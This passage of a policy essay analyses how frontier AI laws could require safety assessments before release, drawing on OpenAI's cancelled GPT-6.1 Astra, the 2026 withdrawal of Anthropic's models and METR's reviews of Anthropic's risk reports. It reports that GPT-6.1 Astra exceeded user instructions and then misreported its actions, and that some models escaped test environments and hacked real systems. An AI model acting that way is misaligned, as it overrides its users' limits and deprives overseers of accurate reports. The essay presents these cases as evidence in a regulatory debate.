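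Under the EU code, signatories should also assess risks throughout a model's development, but the deadline for the full report depends on when the model goes on the market. The US framework lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered, but the order does not require any assessment before staff start using the model.

### A model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

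The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The two faults are worse together because a person who leaves an agent to work alone relies on its account of what happened, and OpenAI had expected the new model to be much better at working without human help.

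This is the best example so far of an assessment working as intended. Researchers tested the model before release, found a serious problem and reported it, and OpenAI changed its plans. No law required that change. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have released the model with a system card describing the same faults, provided that the release was consistent with its own framework.

OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it might have. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the news broke. It therefore gave up an improvement, not its main product. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company behind its rivals, or with nothing else to sell, would have had more reason to launch anyway.

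The public learned of the case because a newspaper found out. A developer owes no transparency report on a model it never deploys, so nearly all published system cards describe models that someone judged safe enough to release. Nobody outside the companies can tell what share of their models they hold back. Cancelling a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

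### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has shown that it can remove a model from the market. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

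Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days later. By then the government had also influenced a release by its rival OpenAI. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

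Anthropic's customers lost models they were already using, while OpenAI's wider group of customers had to wait 12 days for new ones. The Danish regulator attempted the first, more disruptive kind of enforcement with school laptops. METR had evaluated one version of OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before deployment, according to its June progress report (METR (2026)). But the administration has not published what it examined, so nobody can say whether that evaluation or any other affected the model's approval.

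Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare and the Center for American Progress (a left-leaning think tank) articles on the framework, argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy, which would let an administration favour its friends or punish its critics. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had tried to designate a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the dispute mattered more than the model's abilities.

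OpenAI also objected, in milder terms, saying it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that the restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese ones, especially if approvals took months instead of days.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the government needs a statute to impose a permit system, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one. But OpenAI agreed to the limited release, so it had no order to challenge, and Anthropic had its models back within three weeks. A developer that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model may choose to wait rather than sue.

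This makes the federal gate stronger in practice than anything in SB 53, even though only SB 53 is a statute about frontier models. But the gate is a poor way to enforce an assessment, because a developer that wanted to meet the federal government's conditions for a frontier model in June 2026 would have had to guess them. By contrast, Congress had written down ten conditions for Secure Flight before GAO checked it, and GAO published its findings on each.

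### Can an on-time assessment support its conclusion?

A developer can finish its assessment before release, publish it on time and still reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public test of whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions.

The first concerned the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and repeated the criticism in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. By the time METR published its findings on 8 May, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a stronger model that the February report did not cover.

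In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training methods, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

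A conclusion that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities does not carry over to a more capable model. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks would have to show each time that the model still lacks those abilities, or find better evidence that it would not misuse them.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If an assessment often misses danger, a "low risk" rating provides little reassurance, however early the assessment is finished. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the assessment gives a "low risk" rating to 95 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of dangerous ones. After that rating, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 8.6 per cent. If the assessment missed only 10 per cent of dangerous models, the same rating would reduce the chance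 to about 1.2 per cent.

The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review or removed any part of it. They reported that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

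METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared the internal report and extensive private data. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, the point at which the company is supposed to recognise that the danger is growing. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had revised it since its previous report.

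Assessment was difficult partly because Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had "saturated", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. The commentary also says that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The earlier rating had assumed that the classifiers were fully working.

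Anthropic deserves some credit for writing down and sharing its reasoning, since METR could not have criticised it otherwise. A developer that published only a few pages of test scores would give reviewers much less to criticise. The problem also extends beyond Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

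METR's two autumn reviews appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the as-of date for the August report's description of Anthropic's models. Opus 5 came out after that date, so the report did not assess it as a released model. A review that takes three or four months can improve the next assessment but is unlikely to affect the release of the models it covers.

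## How could a frontier AI rule make assessment come first?

A law that reliably put assessment first would probably have to bar deployment until outside evaluators have finished testing the model. Congress came close to this with Secure Flight, when it set ten conditions in advance and had GAO check them. Such a rule would be harder to administer for frontier AI, because developers replace their models quickly and some of the danger comes before release. Some of the most detailed proposals come from Anthropic, one of the companies the law would bind, and critics distrust the proposals partly for that reason.

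### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, describes what they would require:

- The company assesses every frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as at release.
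- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models, and the government can block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do.
- The company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency holds back any model that crosses a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

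Parekh thinks the power to block training is close to a licence to train. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the length of the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. The purpose of the wait is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It would not delay the public release.

The plan goes further than the company's proposal of five months earlier. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wanted developers to publish a system card with each major release and a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would then review the latest risk report. Under that timetable, a model released soon after one report could be on the market for months before an evaluator reviewed the next.

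In a memo published the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies could raise those limits only by proving that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that the memo includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, so nobody could stop a company in a hurry.

### Training, internal use or release

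If the law applies only at public release, a developer can use a dangerous model for months before anyone outside the company examines it. A model can cause harm whether or not it has been released. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that during the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems.

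Before training, however, there is no model to test. Canada deals with a similar lack of information by asking departments for one AIA at the start of design and another before production. A frontier developer could likewise begin with a short plan covering how it will protect the model from theft, which tests it will run during training, and which results would make it stop. It would then test the model before staff used it widely, and test the safeguards before releasing the model to customers.

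Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, needs the strictest deadline because no stop order can get them back once people have downloaded them. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw its hosted models in June 2026 because they ran on computers it controlled or could cut off. In the whale-hunting case, the court required the agency to finish its study before making an irreversible commitment. By that test, a developer could reasonably offer a hosted model to a few customers during a review, but should not publish weights until the review is over.

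Many companies oppose limits on models with public weights. The journalist Mike Masnick (2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. He says the companies seem to recognise that holding these models back would damage the wider industry. A deadline for assessment is milder than a ban, but a small group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay for a long review.

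### Deciding which models count

Organisations that decide for themselves whether they need an assessment often conclude that they don't. Anthropic's June framework gives developers less discretion by setting numerical thresholds. It covers those that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

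David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects to the computing threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of California's. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that a draft bill using it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is probably right that many more companies will pass the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The June framework would still not cover them unless they also met one of the financial tests, though the draft bill may have differed from the framework.

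The financial tests can also let a dangerous model through. Anthropic itself expects the computing power needed to train such a model to fall over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense. But someone has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed that threshold, so the developer would need to do part of the assessment to find out whether the law required an assessment. A workable law could use size and spending to decide which developers must run a short screening test, then require the full review based on the result.

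A frontier AI regulator would have a great advantage over a privacy office because very few companies can afford to train frontier models. If each company had to register a training run before starting it, the regulator would have a nearly complete list and could notice a missing assessment without waiting for a complaint. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat and the DHS privacy office have never had a comparable list.

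### A 30-day review and a 20-day update

Suppose a developer has a model ready on day 0, and outside evaluators need 30 days to test it. On day 20 the developer finishes an improved version, and a second team starts a 30-day test of it. The table compares three rules: a duty to publish the developer's own report at release, a fine for releasing before the outside tests are finished, and a gate.

| Rule | First version released | Second version released | Days of public use before outside tests finish |
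|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at release | Day 0 | Day 20 | 50 |
| Small fine | Day 0 | Day 20 | 50 |
| Fine large enough to deter | Day 30 | Day 50 | None |
| Gate | Day 30 | Day 50 | None |

Under the publication duty, the evaluators report on the first version ten days after the second has replaced it. If the developer keeps releasing a version every 20 days, the public will never use a version that has passed its outside tests. Similarly, Snap's chatbot stayed available while the company produced five DPIAs, of which the regulator accepted only the fifth.

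A fine makes a company wait only if it is large and likely. If a new model brings in an extra $2 million a day, waiting 30 days costs the company $60 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make no difference. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of turnover, would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. That company would wait if it thought the chance of paying the fine was above one in five. Europe's data protection fines have seldom been that large or that likely.

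The gate gives the best result in the table, but updating the model during the review can delay its release. If the developer withdraws the first version on day 20 and submits the second instead, the review starts again and ends on day 50. By then a third version has been ready for ten days. A developer that restarts the review with each new version will never release anything. To release a model, it has to keep one version unchanged until the evaluators finish.

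Evaluators could shorten the second review by testing only what has changed. If that took ten days, both reviews would end on day 30 and the developer could go straight to the second version. But relying on an earlier review is risky. The FBI, for example, added face searches to its photograph database after the database's 2008 PIA. A new version should get a short review only if it is not materially more capable and its safeguards are no weaker. Anthropic proposed much the same test for deciding when a release needs a new system card.

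The developer can also start earlier. If it gives evaluators a nearly finished model 20 days before launch, and they can use most of the results, the delay falls from 30 days to ten. Evaluators who already work inside the company could save still more time.

None of the three rules stops the developer's own staff from using the model on day 0, perhaps to build the second version. Amodei's waiting period is meant to address this. At 60 days, it would outlast the 30-day review, so the developer would have the evaluators' findings before using the model to build a successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the example, that wait would end 16 days before the tests did.

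Any fixed number of days will also become outdated quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did a year earlier. If the developer in the example also doubled its speed, the update would arrive on day 10, and two more versions could be ready by the end of the first review on day 30.

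### Who can refuse, and on what grounds

A developer can hold back its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a law should not depend on developers doing so. Johnson reports that Amodei suggests Congress could give the decision to release a model to an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The agency would then have to be willing to refuse a product that millions of people want, and know enough to justify the refusal.

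Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency could act if the developer has not published the required documents or had the evaluation done, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The third condition would stop a developer from giving evaluators five days for a 30-day job and presenting the result as an assessment.

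One of the framework's options would make the agency sue before it could impose any remedy. That protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also let them deploy before the court ruled. If a judge took 45 days to rule, the public would have had the first version for 20 days and then the second for 25. The Dakota Access pipeline operated for years while judges and the Army Corps dealt with its missing environmental impact statement. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

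Another of its remedies is more promising for ordinary cases. The agency could forbid a developer to release any further covered model until the developer had corrected the violation. A frontier developer usually has another model almost ready, so it would lose money within weeks. The same ban would mean little to a pipeline company, which may build only one pipeline.

Any power to stop a release can also be used to hurt a company for political reasons. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 began with a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Masnick (2026) adds that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon was one of Anthropic's biggest investors. A jailbreak can be a good reason to act, but the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic, and several journalists,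 including Combs (2026) in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised the question of its motives.

Opponents and supporters of regulation drew different lessons. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who favour light regulation, objected to the escalation in government intervention, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw further evidence that companies need a more stable system. Hendrix's argument is stronger, because the government used its power without any licensing law. A statute with published grounds, equal treatment for equally capable models and quick appeals would have given Anthropic something to enforce. Even under such a statute, an official could still apply a vague phrase such as "significant risk"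 more strictly to an enemy than to a friend.

### Staff, fees and missed deadlines

If six developers each submit a version every 20 days, and each review occupies one team for 30 days, the evaluators need nine teams working all year. If each team has ten people and each person costs $500,000 a year, the teams cost $45 million a year, or $7.5 million per developer. That is less than 1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on research, but more than a third of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million.

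Qualified evaluators may be harder to find than funding. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposals, describing them as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. If Congress required outside evaluation before there were enough evaluators, it would repeat the mistake San Diego made with its surveillance technology ordinance, which the city had to amend after reviews piled up.

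Evaluators should not depend on the goodwill of the company they are testing. New York's employers choose and pay their own bias auditors, and some have declined to post the results. Anthropic suggests that an agency could prevent "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random, with funding from the government or a common industry fund. For now, Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture voluntarily, so it could presumably end the arrangement.

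Embedded evaluators could lose some of the independence that Shapiro's analysts valued. An evaluator based at Anthropic will hear about a problem early but may come to see it as the company does. The law could assign embedded evaluators to gather the evidence and a separate team to decide whether it is good enough.

The law must also specify what happens when a review is late. With six teams instead of nine, the evaluators could finish only two-thirds of the reviews. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, the remaining third of the models would be released untested. If it meant automatic refusal, an agency could block a company by doing nothing. NEPA offers a compromise. A sponsor can ask a court to set a new deadline for a late agency but still cannot start without the permit. The law could also allow a small release of a hosted model after the deadline passes, with the full release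 waiting for the result, but developers should not publish weights until the review is finished. The review period should pause whenever the developer is slow to answer questions, as it can when a European regulator reviews a DPIA.

### Would the rules protect large companies?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. The startup in the staffing example supports his argument, since a fee that a large developer would hardly notice could ruin a small one.

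That is a strong argument for exempting small companies but a weaker one against any gate, and Amodei's outline already applies only to companies at or near the frontier. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and alter, so a wide exemption could leave risky models uncovered. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a different position from Sacks. He wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Congress could meet part of that objection by having people with no stake in either company write the thresholds and the tests.

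Sacks prefers product liability to official approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to test early, and nobody has to staff an agency. But a court awards damages only after somebody has been hurt, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI safety, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the law should keep liability and add regulation, but otherwise considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

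### Delay, paperwork and foreign rivals

Amodei's company recently chose to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares nevertheless rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of how much waiting harms a company, particularly one that had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier. A legal deadline should hurt each company less than a voluntary one, because its American rivals would have to wait as well.

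Reviewing a model before deployment also delays its benefits to users. Parekh notes that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. If a review keeps a model like that from other companies for 30 days, their flaws go unfixed for longer. Evaluators could limit this harm by letting trusted security teams use the model during the review, though each team's access would give someone another opportunity to steal or misuse it.

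The review could also produce long documents with little insight, as environmental reviews sometimes have. Selbst expected many companies to treat algorithmic assessments as forms to fill in. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". As a remedy, Anthropic proposes showing evaluators the unredacted report and letting them publish their disagreements. Congress could also set conditions for the model itself, as it did for Secure Flight, so that a developer had to show that its safeguards resisted attack rather than just describe them at length.

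Slowing American companies might help Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Parekh. A 30-day review before release would delay every model by about the same amount, so it would set the country back a month in total, however many models were reviewed. But delays from the proposed wait before using a model to build its successor could accumulate. With two generations a year, a company might lose 120 to 180 days of the new models' help each year, although it could keep using its older models while it waited.

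AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to distil (that is, to use the models' answers to train their own). How far this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which outsiders cannot easily measure. It also would not stop a foreign developer from building a capable model independently and publishing it for anyone to download. An American agency cannot refuse that release, so Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.
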